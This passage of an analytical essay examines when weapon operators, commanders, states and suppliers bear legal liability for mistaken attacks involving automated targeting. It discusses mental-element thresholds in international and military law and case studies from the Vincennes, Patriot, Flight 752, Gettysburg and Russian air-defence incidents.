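At a criminal trial, by contrast, doubt benefits the accused. In the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the prosecution must show that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An operator who breaks the rule that a person should be treated as a civilian in case of doubt can therefore still be entitled to an acquittal if the prosecution cannot show this.

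Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the ban on attacking civilians. The legal scholar Abhimanyu Jain argues that it doesn't. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on autonomous weapons and war crimes, Gaeta and Bo lean towards the opposite view. They point out that the ban contains no exception for mistakes, and that the general rules on state responsibility do not list error as an excuse. If they are right, a state can owe reparation for a strike even though the operator did nothing blameworthy. On Jain's view, the victims would have no claim based on the ban, a result that is harder to accept when the state chose the equipment and the pace.

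Time pressure does not rule out intent, because a person can recognise a red cross and decide to fire at it within two seconds. Time pressure mostly makes it harder to prove what the operator noticed.

### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The mental element of an offence can be one of several states of mind. Operators act with *intent* if they mean to hit an ambulance. They act with *knowledge* if they are practically certain that the vehicle is an ambulance, even if they would prefer it to be something else. *Recklessness* means realising that it may well be an ambulance and firing without a good reason for taking that risk. *Negligence* means not realising it when a reasonable operator would have. (Many European legal systems use *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it. It overlaps heavily with recklessness.)

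The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets the highest bar. Article 8 covers intentionally directing attacks against civilians or medical transport using the red cross or red crescent. For disproportionate attacks, the attacker must know that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. It treats a result as intended if the person means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed in the case of Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga that foreseeing and accepting a risk is not enough.

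Article 85 of Additional Protocol I covers attacks on civilians made "wilfully". *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the criminal lawyer Marta Bo (2022), explains that lawyers have interpreted this to include recklessness. The attack must also cause death or serious injury, so an operator who deliberately fires at civilians and misses has committed a crime under the Rome Statute but not under Article 85.

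The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness in the Galić case, and the committee that reviewed the Grdelica bombing applied a similar threshold. The tribunal also treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as did the ICC later in the case against another Congolese commander, Bosco Ntaganda. Bo sees a difficulty with this because someone who attacks indiscriminately usually isn't aiming at civilians or at anything else in particular, and neither treaty defines a separate crime for simply failing to distinguish.

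States can set lower thresholds in their own law, though Chatham House argues that the gravity of an international crime weighs against convicting people who were not at fault. Ordinary military offences carry less stigma and often require only negligence. In American military law, for example, people commit dereliction of duty if they fail to perform a duty they knew or should have known about, whether wilfully, through neglect or through inexcusable inefficiency.

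| Law | Least blameworthy state of mind that is enough | Must someone die or suffer serious injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, attacks on civilians | Intent and knowledge | No |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 85 | Recklessness, on the usual reading | Yes |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, Galić case | Recklessness | Yes |
| American dereliction of duty | Negligence | No |

An operator who carelessly overlooks a sign that a vehicle is an ambulance is therefore safe from the first three and exposed to the fourth. But the American rules exclude ineptitude, so they shouldn't punish someone who tried hard but lacked the ability. That could protect an operator who was never taught to read the display.

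Procedures can increase this kind of exposure. If a unit orders its operators to check a second camera before every approval, that order creates a duty. If the unit then allows eight seconds for an approval that takes twenty with the camera, operators will routinely break the rule, and a prosecutor will have a clear breach to cite after a mistake. The operators could answer that compliance was impossible, but they would be better off if the unit had matched its checklist to the time available.

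### Mistakes and orders

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required mental element. An operator who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an army truck doesn't intend to attack an ambulance, so on the article's wording even an unreasonable mistake should defeat the charge. But the more unreasonable the mistake, the less likely judges are to believe the operator made it. Hayashi and Lingaas's collection treats reasonableness as part of the defence itself. In American courts-martial, an honest mistake is enough where the offence requires intent or knowledge of the fact in question, but for lesser mental elements the mistake must also be reasonable.

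Superior orders are a narrower defence. Under Article 33, the person must have been legally obliged to obey, must not have known that the order was unlawful, and the order must not have been manifestly unlawful. A software recommendation doesn't qualify because it isn't an order from a superior, but a superior's order to approve whatever the software flags might qualify. Such an order isn't manifestly unlawful in the way an order to bomb a hospital is, so an operator could plausibly rely on it until it became clear that the flagged targets included civilians.

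### MH17 and combatant immunity

These defences matter less to most soldiers than *combatant immunity*. In a war between states, members of the armed forces may take part in the fighting, and an enemy state cannot prosecute them for acts that comply with the laws of war. The immunity does not cover war crimes or stop a soldier's own state from applying its military law. Fighters without this immunity can be charged with murder for killing enemy soldiers.

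On 17 July 2014, a Buk air defence missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, killing all 298 people on board. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder and of causing the crash, sentenced them to life imprisonment and acquitted a fourth. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Life imprisonment for causing Flight MH17 to crash*, the crew that fired the missile seem to have believed that the airliner was a military aircraft.

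That mistake did not help the accused. They were on trial for murder under ordinary criminal law, which requires an intention to kill people, and military aircraft carry people too. The court also inferred premeditation from the nature of the weapon, because a crew must transport a Buk launcher, choose a site for it and follow a technical procedure to fire it. Given this preparation, it made little difference how many seconds the crew had at the screen.

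The court found that Russia had been directing the separatists since about mid-May 2014, which made the conflict international. Members of Russia's armed forces could therefore have claimed immunity for lawful acts of war. But the court held that the separatist fighters did not belong to those forces, and so had no such immunity, because both Russia and the accused denied Russian involvement.

A regular soldier who made the same honest mistake in a war between states would probably face no murder charge from the enemy, and no war-crime charge, because the soldier would not have intended to attack civilians. The soldier might answer only to superiors, while someone who was not a regular soldier in such a war could go to prison for life after looking at the same radar symbol for the same ten seconds.

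None of the four defendants fired the missile. Sergey Dubinskiy had arranged for the launcher to come to Ukraine, and Leonid Kharchenko had escorted it and had it guarded. Igor Girkin was the separatists' highest military leader. The judges could not prove that he knew about this particular launcher in advance, but held that he had accepted the use of such a weapon and the deaths it would cause. The court acquitted Oleg Pulatov, who knew the launcher was there, because there was no evidence that he played an active or crucial part in using it. The judgment shows that a court can convict people who were far from the console. This was fairly easy here because mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft was no defence to murder, whereas the same mistake would defeat most war-crime charges.

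### An ambulance approved in eight seconds

Suppose a decision-support system labels a vehicle as an ammunition truck. The operator, a regular soldier in a war between states, sees the label, a score and a thermal image, and approves a strike after eight seconds because the vehicle is about to enter a tunnel. The vehicle is actually an ambulance with a red crescent on its roof, but the thermal image does not show colours. The strike kills the driver and a patient.

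On these facts, the operator has probably committed no crime. The state may still have broken the law, for instance if the ambulance service had reported its route and nobody passed this on. Superiors can also remove the operator from the post. The table shows how changing one fact affects the outcome.

| Facts | War crime, Rome Statute | War crime, Protocol standard | National military offence |
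|---|---|---|---|
| As above | No | No | Unlikely |
| The operator read a warning and ignored it | Only if practically certain that it was an ambulance | Likely | Likely |
| The operator overlooked the warning | No | No | Yes, if a reasonable operator would have seen it |
| The operator knew that one label in ten was wrong | No | Possible | Possible |
| The operator only failed to veto the attack | Doubtful, even with intent | Possible, with recklessness and a real chance to stop it | Likely, if inattentive |
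| The target was a friendly aircraft | No | No | Yes, if negligent |

If a warning reading "possible medical vehicle" appeared on the screen and the operator read it, firing looks reckless unless the operator had a strong reason to discount it. The system's log would show that the warning appeared, but not that the operator read it. A click to dismiss the warning is better evidence that the operator read it, although people often dismiss warnings without reading them. If the same warning appeared on 60 targets a day and was nearly always wrong, it would protect the system's designers more than it protected ambulances, and an operator might reasonably have stopped paying attention to it.

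When an operator approves a single target knowing there is a 10% chance of error, the error is far from practically certain. Whether the approval is reckless depends on what the operator stood to gain by taking the risk and how easily they could have reduced it. The risk is easier to justify if the truck is supplying guns that are shelling a town than if it is parked and a colour camera would have resolved the doubt in five seconds.

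If 50 labels each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. A commander who orders strikes on all 50 can therefore be practically certain that at least one will hit the wrong target, even though no operator knows that any particular vehicle is mislabelled. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that every commander in a long war knows some strikes will go wrong, and that this doesn't amount to directing attacks at civilians. That reply is convincing if nobody could reasonably have reduced the error rate, but much less so if the commander knew about the 10% and told staff to skip a check that would have caught most of the errors.

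An operator might fail to veto an attack by a system that fires by itself unless someone stops it. The treaties describe unlawful attacks as acts, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Failing to verify a target or suspend an attack breaches the duty to take precautions, but Bo points out that neither treaty makes that breach a crime in itself.

A prosecutor would therefore have to rely on "commission by omission", which treats a person's failure to prevent harm like an act if they had a duty to prevent it. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) gives the example of someone who could easily save a drowning person and chooses not to. A lifeguard would be a closer comparison, because not every country requires a passer-by to help. Most national criminal codes accept the doctrine in some form, and Article 86 of the Protocol requires states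 to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no equivalent clause. Its negotiators deleted a draft provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means.

The operator must also have been able to stop the attack. If the warning appeared two seconds before launch and a person needs four to read it and react, the operator had no real opportunity to intervene. Bo treats control as the basis for this kind of liability and therefore wants a treaty obligation to keep weapons under human control. Such an obligation would help prosecutors and victims. Whether it helped operators would depend on how much time they had to act, because a stop button that nobody can press in time makes them look responsible for attacks they cannot prevent.

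The prosecution could avoid some of these problems by charging the operator with switching on the automatic mode, which is plainly an act. The outcome of the trial would then depend on what the operator knew at that moment.

War-crimes law doesn't normally cover attacks on allied warplanes, but an operator who shoots down a friendly aircraft can still face charges for military offences such as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide. The operator might claim self-defence, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait did. Where negligence is enough for conviction, though, the operator's belief that a missile was coming generally has to be reasonable.

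### Fault before the eight seconds

Courts convict drivers who fall asleep and hit a cyclist, even though they could not have braked while asleep, because they were awake when they decided to keep driving while tired. Lawyers call this *prior fault*. If nobody could have recognised the ambulance in eight seconds, the fault may lie in the earlier decision to allow only eight seconds. The person who chose the operating mode, the number of staff or the rate of attacks was usually under much less time pressure. Someone who sets a quota of 1,200 approvals in an eight-hour shift can calculate beforehand that it leaves 24 seconds for each.

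The Nuremberg judgment that excused Rendulic over Finnmark supports this. The judges held that commanders must obtain adequate reports of what is happening in their area, and that one who fails to do so cannot "plead his own dereliction as a defence". They also held that commanders normally answer for the results of their general policies, but not for someone else's decision in a sudden emergency while they were absent, unless they later approve it. A quota is a policy, so a commander who sets one would normally answer for its results. The comparison has limits, because these passages concerned mass killings and deportations, reports of which filled the commanders' own files. Still, a commander who never asks how long approvals take is ignoring a similar duty to find out.

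Even when they rely on prior fault, prosecutors would have to prove that the commander had the required state of mind when setting the quota. Under the Rome Statute they would usually fail, because most commanders who set a fast pace hope to hit the right targets. They would have a better chance with recklessness under the Protocol if someone had warned the commander about the errors. Dereliction of duty is easier still to prove.

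*Command responsibility* tends to fail in the cases where prior fault matters most, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps in response. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the threshold is much lower than for the person who fires. But if the operator is innocent because eight seconds was too little time, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. The machine can't count as the subordinate, because it can't commit a crime.

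Under the Rome Statute, a person can also commit a crime "through another person", even if that other person is not criminally responsible. A commander who knew that a list was full of civilians and gave it to unsuspecting operators could be guilty although the operators were not. But the commander would need full intent and knowledge, so this rule does not cover one who was merely careless.

Prior fault can also count against the operator. Comparing an operator to the tired driver is usually unfair if the operator simply took the job knowing that eight seconds was too short, because a driver can pull over, while a soldier who refuses an order may commit an offence. The comparison is much fairer if the operator made the problem worse, for instance by switching off a warning or setting a zero override time without orders.

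If an operator knows that the decision time is too short but can't change it, reporting the problem seems right. A commander who has been told about the problem has a much weaker excuse later. Unfortunately, the report also proves that the operator was aware of the risk, which is part of recklessness. Courts should give the report much more weight as evidence of care than as evidence of recklessness, since otherwise a lawyer might advise operators to write nothing down.

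### A responsibility gap or too much exposure

Some scholars fear that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful attacks that involve automation. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which Bo argues that even a lower threshold such as *dolus eventualis* would often not cover operators who work with machines. Automation changes what operators can know, so they may never become aware of the particular risk that materialises.

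Heller finds this worry unconvincing because soldiers already escape criminal liability when they mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank or when a reliable missile malfunctions. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they increase the number of such cases. Bo (2025) replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the existing accountability gap is not inevitable, and that people too readily use the word "mistake" for failures of the whole targeting process. She also points to "forced errors", in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it unavoidable.

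In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes how a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it is hard to say that anyone intended those deaths, because the operators chose a category of target and not a victim.

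That is true of the deaths, but the operators chose the petrol station's tanks as the target. If the station was a civilian object and they knew it, deliberately attacking it could be a war crime whoever died. If it supplied the Ukrainian army, the questions are whether they expected excessive civilian harm and took feasible precautions. The case is weaker evidence of a gap than it first appears. A drone that flew to the wrong town because of a software fault would be a better example.

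Others, such as Ford in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, argue that existing law is sufficient for most autonomous weapons. This is easier to accept for the rules on conduct than for criminal liability, where omissions and command responsibility raise real difficulties.

The opposite worry is that operators will take the blame for everyone else. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) argues that relying on a human in the loop leaves the last person legally responsible for results they could not realistically predict or prevent. Bo shares this concern and cites research on aviation, where pilots were still blamed for accidents even as automation took over more of the flying. The American government has conceded part of the point, in a statement that could help a defence lawyer. Its delegation in Geneva said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button"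 to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

Both worries can be justified because they concern different kinds of law. War-crimes law requires a guilty mind, which a hurried operator rarely has, so nobody may be convicted. Military law can punish negligence, and superiors can remove someone without proving any offence. The operator is easy to identify, while responsibility for a quota or a bad software setting may be spread over a dozen people. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so any forecast of what courts will do is partly guesswork.

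A real gap exists only where someone was seriously at fault and no offence fits what they did. If everyone took reasonable care and an ambulance was still hit, no one should be convicted, although the victims should receive compensation.

### Moving liability to commanders, states and suppliers

States could make it an offence for commanders to recklessly set conditions in which operators cannot take the required precautions. Because the offence would punish the commander's own decision, prosecutors would not have to prove that the operator committed a crime. Judges would have to allow for emergencies, since a commander under heavy attack may have no better option than an automatic mode. Enforcement could be a bigger problem, because in the American military commanders decide whether to prosecute dereliction of duty, and senior officers may be reluctant to prosecute a commander over a pace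 of attacks that they themselves approved.

An article in Small Wars Journal proposes a "time test", under which legal reviews would set realistic standards for how long a person needs to assess a recommendation. This is a sensible addition because reviewers would consider the question before anyone has died. If a review found that operators need 20 seconds and a commander allowed eight, the finding would help to prove the commander's fault and defend the operator. The review would have to cover each way of using the system, since 20 seconds may be enough in a desert but far too short in a city.

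The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" that would make the *state* pay victims without requiring them to prove what anyone was thinking. Operators would also have less reason to hide mistakes if an admission led to compensation instead of a trial. The obstacles are mostly political. States rarely accept legal liability for wartime harm, foreign courts often cannot hear claims against them, and a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of attacking quickly. Compensation shouldn't replace prosecuting someone who deliberately fires at an ambulance.

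Interest in suppliers has grown because they now stay involved after delivery. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) notes that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates, and that armed forces without enough technical knowledge may depend on the supplier's advice while using them. Such a supplier may learn about an error rate before the operators do.

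The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), published on its law blog in October, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute for complicity in war crimes. Complicity fits suppliers better than direct responsibility because they provide the means and someone else attacks. But the ICC can try only individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge an executive or engineer rather than the company. Someone who aids a crime must also do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a supplier's purpose is usually to sell software. A separate provision, which is easier to satisfy, covers people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, but it still requires a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake about the ambulance, there is no war crime for the supplier to be complicit in, and command responsibility fails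 for the same reason.

Supplier liability under the Statute is therefore most realistic when a supplier keeps the system running despite knowing that the customer is deliberately attacking civilians. There is precedent for holding individuals liable. In 1946 a British military court convicted two managers whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Nazi concentration camps and who knew that the SS used it to kill people. Supplying a classifier that sometimes confuses ambulances with trucks is a very different act.

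Civil claims for defective products would be a better way to hold careless suppliers liable, because they do not depend on anyone's intent. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the American government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system, but in 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, holding that US law does not allow such suits over combat. As long as that remains the rule, an American supplier faces little risk of liability to the families of people its software misidentifies, while the operator who approved the strike can still face a court-martial.

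## What has happened to operators after mistaken attacks

War-crimes law rarely applies to an operator who makes a mistaken attack in a hurry, so the known sanctions come mostly from military courts and superior officers. Outcomes range from no punishment for an attack that killed 290 people to 13 years in prison for one that killed 176.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and warplanes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. He had learned of a possible threat about four minutes before deciding, but was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General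 George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

The ship's radar data showed a climbing aircraft, and its main radar system held only an IFF code of the kind airliners use. However, the identification supervisor's console had once picked up a military code. The console kept querying the area around the Bandar Abbas airfield until someone moved the setting by hand, so the code may have come from a warplane on the ground there. Most of the team then took the airliner for an F-14 fighter, although one officer suggested that it might be commercial.

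When the aircraft was 20 miles away, an officer asked to fire, but the captain held off. In the 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though the petty officer's own display would have shown it climbing. The senior air defence officer passed the report to the captain without checking the display directly in front of them.

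Shortage of time excuses much of what went wrong on the Vincennes, but not the officer's failure to double-check the altitude. Reading it twice takes a few seconds, and the officer had at least 20. The captain was less able to check it, because the large screen he relied on could not show altitude in real time.

Crist found that the captain had decided correctly on the facts available, but sent the air defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure for not making sure the information was accurate. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined the decision, found no culpable conduct on board and recommended cancelling the letter. Crowe added that such letters were meant to be private lessons, and that this was hardly possible after so much publicity. The Secretary of Defense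 had the letter withdrawn, and no officer or sailor was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Crowe was not a detached reviewer, because soon after the shootdown he had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry found it was climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe may only have been repeating what the ship had reported, but it would have been better for someone else to judge whether the crew's mistakes were culpable.

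### The Patriot batteries, 2003

American investigators cleared the Patriot crew that had about a minute to decide before shooting down the British Tornado. The Ministry of Defence summary records that the battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. It could therefore query only the encrypted mode, which had probably failed on the Tornado. The crew's training had also not focused on identifying false alarms.

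On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile.

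The matching radar reports shouldn't have made the operators much more confident. If two radars each make independent mistakes one time in 100, both will be wrong only one time in 10,000. But if they run the same software and the aircraft's flight path causes the software to misidentify it, the second report adds almost no evidence.

The command centre ordered the battery to launch status, and the battery fired two interceptors. According to ARI, the tactical director did not expect the launchers to fire by themselves. NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says the investigation found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. Central Command still decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

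Outside the two investigations, reviewers mostly blamed the system and the training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false missiles for nine real ones. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

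The two mistaken attacks made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Army studied the operators' performance rather than prosecuting them.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then head of the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. He said the operator needed approval to fire but could not get it because communications had failed.

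According to Human Rights Watch, Iran's accident investigators said the launcher's radar was misaligned by 105 degrees. An error that large could make an aircraft due north of the launcher appear slightly south of east on the screen. The operator would then have been relying on false information, and whoever should have aligned the radar would have made a serious mistake before the ten seconds began.

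In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the missile system to 13 years in prison, ten of them enforceable. Nine other members of the armed forces received one to three years. The official case against the commander rests largely on firing without approval. That is a real breach if the rules were clear, because the commander could have held fire in the ten seconds available. But the communications failure is a good argument for a lighter sentence, unless the rules told a crew without communications to hold fire. The ten-second limit also doesn't explain the second missile, which Iran's aviation authority said reached the aircraft about 25 seconds after the first.

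Outsiders can't tell how the court weighed any of this. Human Rights Watch says the trial lacked any transparency and the authorities gave the victims' families no details of the judicial investigation. Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Ukraine said the whole process lacked impartiality. Their objection applies however long the sentence is, because a secret trial may punish the right person for the wrong reason, or protect others who were more to blame.

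### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship had also had trouble for weeks with its IFF and Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown, 21 December GMT.

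The cruiser Gettysburg had not helped plan that night's air strikes on Yemen, and many of its watch team did not understand when the jets would return. When the Houthis struck back sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to voice concern. As the jets returned to the carrier, the cruiser's watch was changing over, a landing helicopter reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft was malfunctioning. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship missiles.

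The Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 pm, destroying one jet and missing another by about 100 feet. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a missile. Almost five minutes then passed without an order to cease fire. The delay probably made no difference to those two jets, but the ship was also tracking a third. It did not fire at the third jet, so the delay did no further harm.

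Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. The investigators called the captain's decision unreasonable and imprudent and found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

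The captain of the Gettysburg faced a stricter test than the captain of the Vincennes. In the Vincennes case, Crist and Crowe asked whether firing was reasonable given what the team had told the captain. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision against the "totality of information available" to the captain, though they acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained it. By their standard, the fact that the Vincennes's consoles showed the aircraft climbing would have counted heavily against its captain. The newer test gives captains a reason to make sure such information reaches them, but it can become unfair if investigators count every number on every screen as available to one person.

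The investigation also criticised more senior officers, finding that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the report, wrote that "as the Fleet Commander, I failed to effectively assess the total risk". TWZ reports that the Navy discovered the IFF problem affected more than its cruisers and has spent over $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

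On the public evidence, the Navy did not remove the captain for the shootdown, though it may have imposed a sanction that it did not make public. Several reports say that the Navy "relieved" the captain in January 2025, but navies use that word for any handover of command. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary ceremony and does not mention the shootdown. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that officials told Military.com the handover was on schedule, but couldn't immediately say whether the captain had received the customary award.

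The Navy has kept secret any measures it took against the operators. According to the Washington Examiner, a senior official told reporters that measures after the Truman group's mishaps could range from removing a sailor's watch qualification until they requalified to administrative procedures under military law. Secrecy protects junior sailors from public blame, but it also keeps other crews from learning which mistakes the Navy considers punishable. Some accounts from the Truman's aviators reached social media, which investigators attributed partly to anger at an apparent lack of accountability.

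### Prison for firing and for not firing

In late 2023 a Russian air defence crew in occupied Crimea shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter, killing the three people on board. The duty officer, Captain Igor Pashkov, had received a report of a low, slow target. The Moscow Times' *Russian Soldier Jailed for Accidentally Shooting Down Friendly Helicopter* (2025), citing the newspaper Kommersant, says the crew chief later said it was a helicopter flying with its lights on. Pashkov did not believe this, and a check showed no friendly aircraft nearby. The missile destroyed the helicopter two minutes after the first report.

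Pashkov pleaded guilty to breaking the rules of combat duty, according to Zadorozhnyy (2025), in *Russian officer jailed for accidentally shooting down own helicopter in Crimea*. A military court sentenced Pashkov to three years in prison and ordered payments of 5 million roubles (about $49,000) to the defence ministry, which had asked for 204 million, and 1 million to each widow. An appeal court cut the prison term by two months.

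A conviction is easier to justify here than for the Patriot crew, because someone had correctly identified the target in time. But the check that showed no friendly aircraft was also wrong, and Pashkov may not have caused that error.

A Moscow military court sentenced Lieutenant Colonel Anatoly Bondarev and Major Dmitry Dmitrakov to four years each for failing to repel a Ukrainian ballistic missile strike on an ammunition depot in the Belgorod region. The strike killed seven Russian servicemen and wounded 43. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that both officers pleaded not guilty at a closed trial, and that this was the first successful prosecution of its kind. Russian authorities open a criminal investigation after every successful Ukrainian attack.

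Suppose an operator cared only about avoiding prison and expected the same sentences of 34 months for shooting down a friendly aircraft and 48 months for letting an enemy one through. If *p* is the chance that an unknown target is hostile, the expected sentence is 34 × (1 − *p*) months for firing and 48 × *p* months for holding fire. The two are equal at *p* = 34 ÷ 82, or about 41%, so this operator would fire at some targets that were more likely friendly than hostile.

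The result depends on the chance of conviction. If courts convicted only one in ten of those who let an enemy through, the operator would hold fire unless the target was at least 88% likely to be hostile. Few people would do this calculation in a command post, and two convictions are a weak basis for predicting sentences. Still, punishing both mistakes pushes operators towards whichever one they expect the authorities to forgive, and doesn't necessarily make them more careful.

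The US Navy has also put pressure on captains both to fire in time and to avoid mistaken attacks. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy removed and reprimanded the captain and issued revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that commanders need not wait to be shot at. The captain of the Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later.

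### What the sanctions follow

| Case | Time to decide | Deaths | Breach of procedure found | Known sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under a minute at the end | 290 civilians | Errors, but no culpable conduct | None; the Pentagon withdrew a letter of censure |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | 2 British aircrew | No | None |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | 1 American pilot | Yes | None |
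| Flight 752, 2020 | Ten seconds, officially | 176 civilians | Yes, officially | 13 years for the commander; one to three years for nine others |
| Russian helicopter, 2023 | Up to two minutes | 3 Russian aircrew | Yes | 2 years 10 months, and damages |
| Belgorod depot | Unclear | 7 Russian servicemen | Yes, at a closed trial | 4 years each for two officers |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Enough, according to investigators | None | Yes | Undisclosed |

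The table does not show lighter sanctions for people who had less time to decide. The person with the least time, ten seconds, received the longest sentence. The times aren't strictly comparable, because the official figure of ten seconds may leave out a period when the airliner was already on the screen.

The number of deaths doesn't explain the pattern either. The deadliest mistake led to no punishment, while the crew of the Gettysburg, whose mistake killed nobody, apparently faced some measures.

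*Breach of procedure* better explains who was punished. Investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado of any breach, and nobody punished them, while every prison sentence followed an alleged breach. The main exception is the F/A-18 case, in which investigators found a violation but recommended no discipline. The reasoning may also be circular, because the state that decides whether to punish also decides whether there was a breach, and after a bad outcome it can usually find a rule that somebody broke.

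The nationality of the armed force fits the outcomes best. None of the American cases led to a known prison sentence, and all three Iranian and Russian ones did. If three prison sentences were distributed at random among seven cases, they would all fall on the non-American cases only one time in 35. But these cases aren't a random sample. The Russian ones became known because courts convicted someone, and the American ones because the military published reports. A Russian crew quietly forgiven by its superiors or an American sailor demoted in private would not appear in the table.

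The victims' nationality seems to matter less. American crews went unpunished after killing Iranians, Britons and an American. For Russia, the best test would be Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which Russian air defences damaged in December 2024, causing a crash that killed 38 people. If prosecutors treated the air defence crew more leniently than Pashkov, it would suggest that Russian courts protect Russian forces more than foreign passengers.

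The American crews may instead have gone unpunished because they fired in perceived self-defence and their superiors wanted the next crew to fire too. The Kabul strike cell, which also believed it was stopping an imminent attack, was not punished either. This fits the facts about as well as nationality does, and seven cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Moral crumple zones and "cooked apples"

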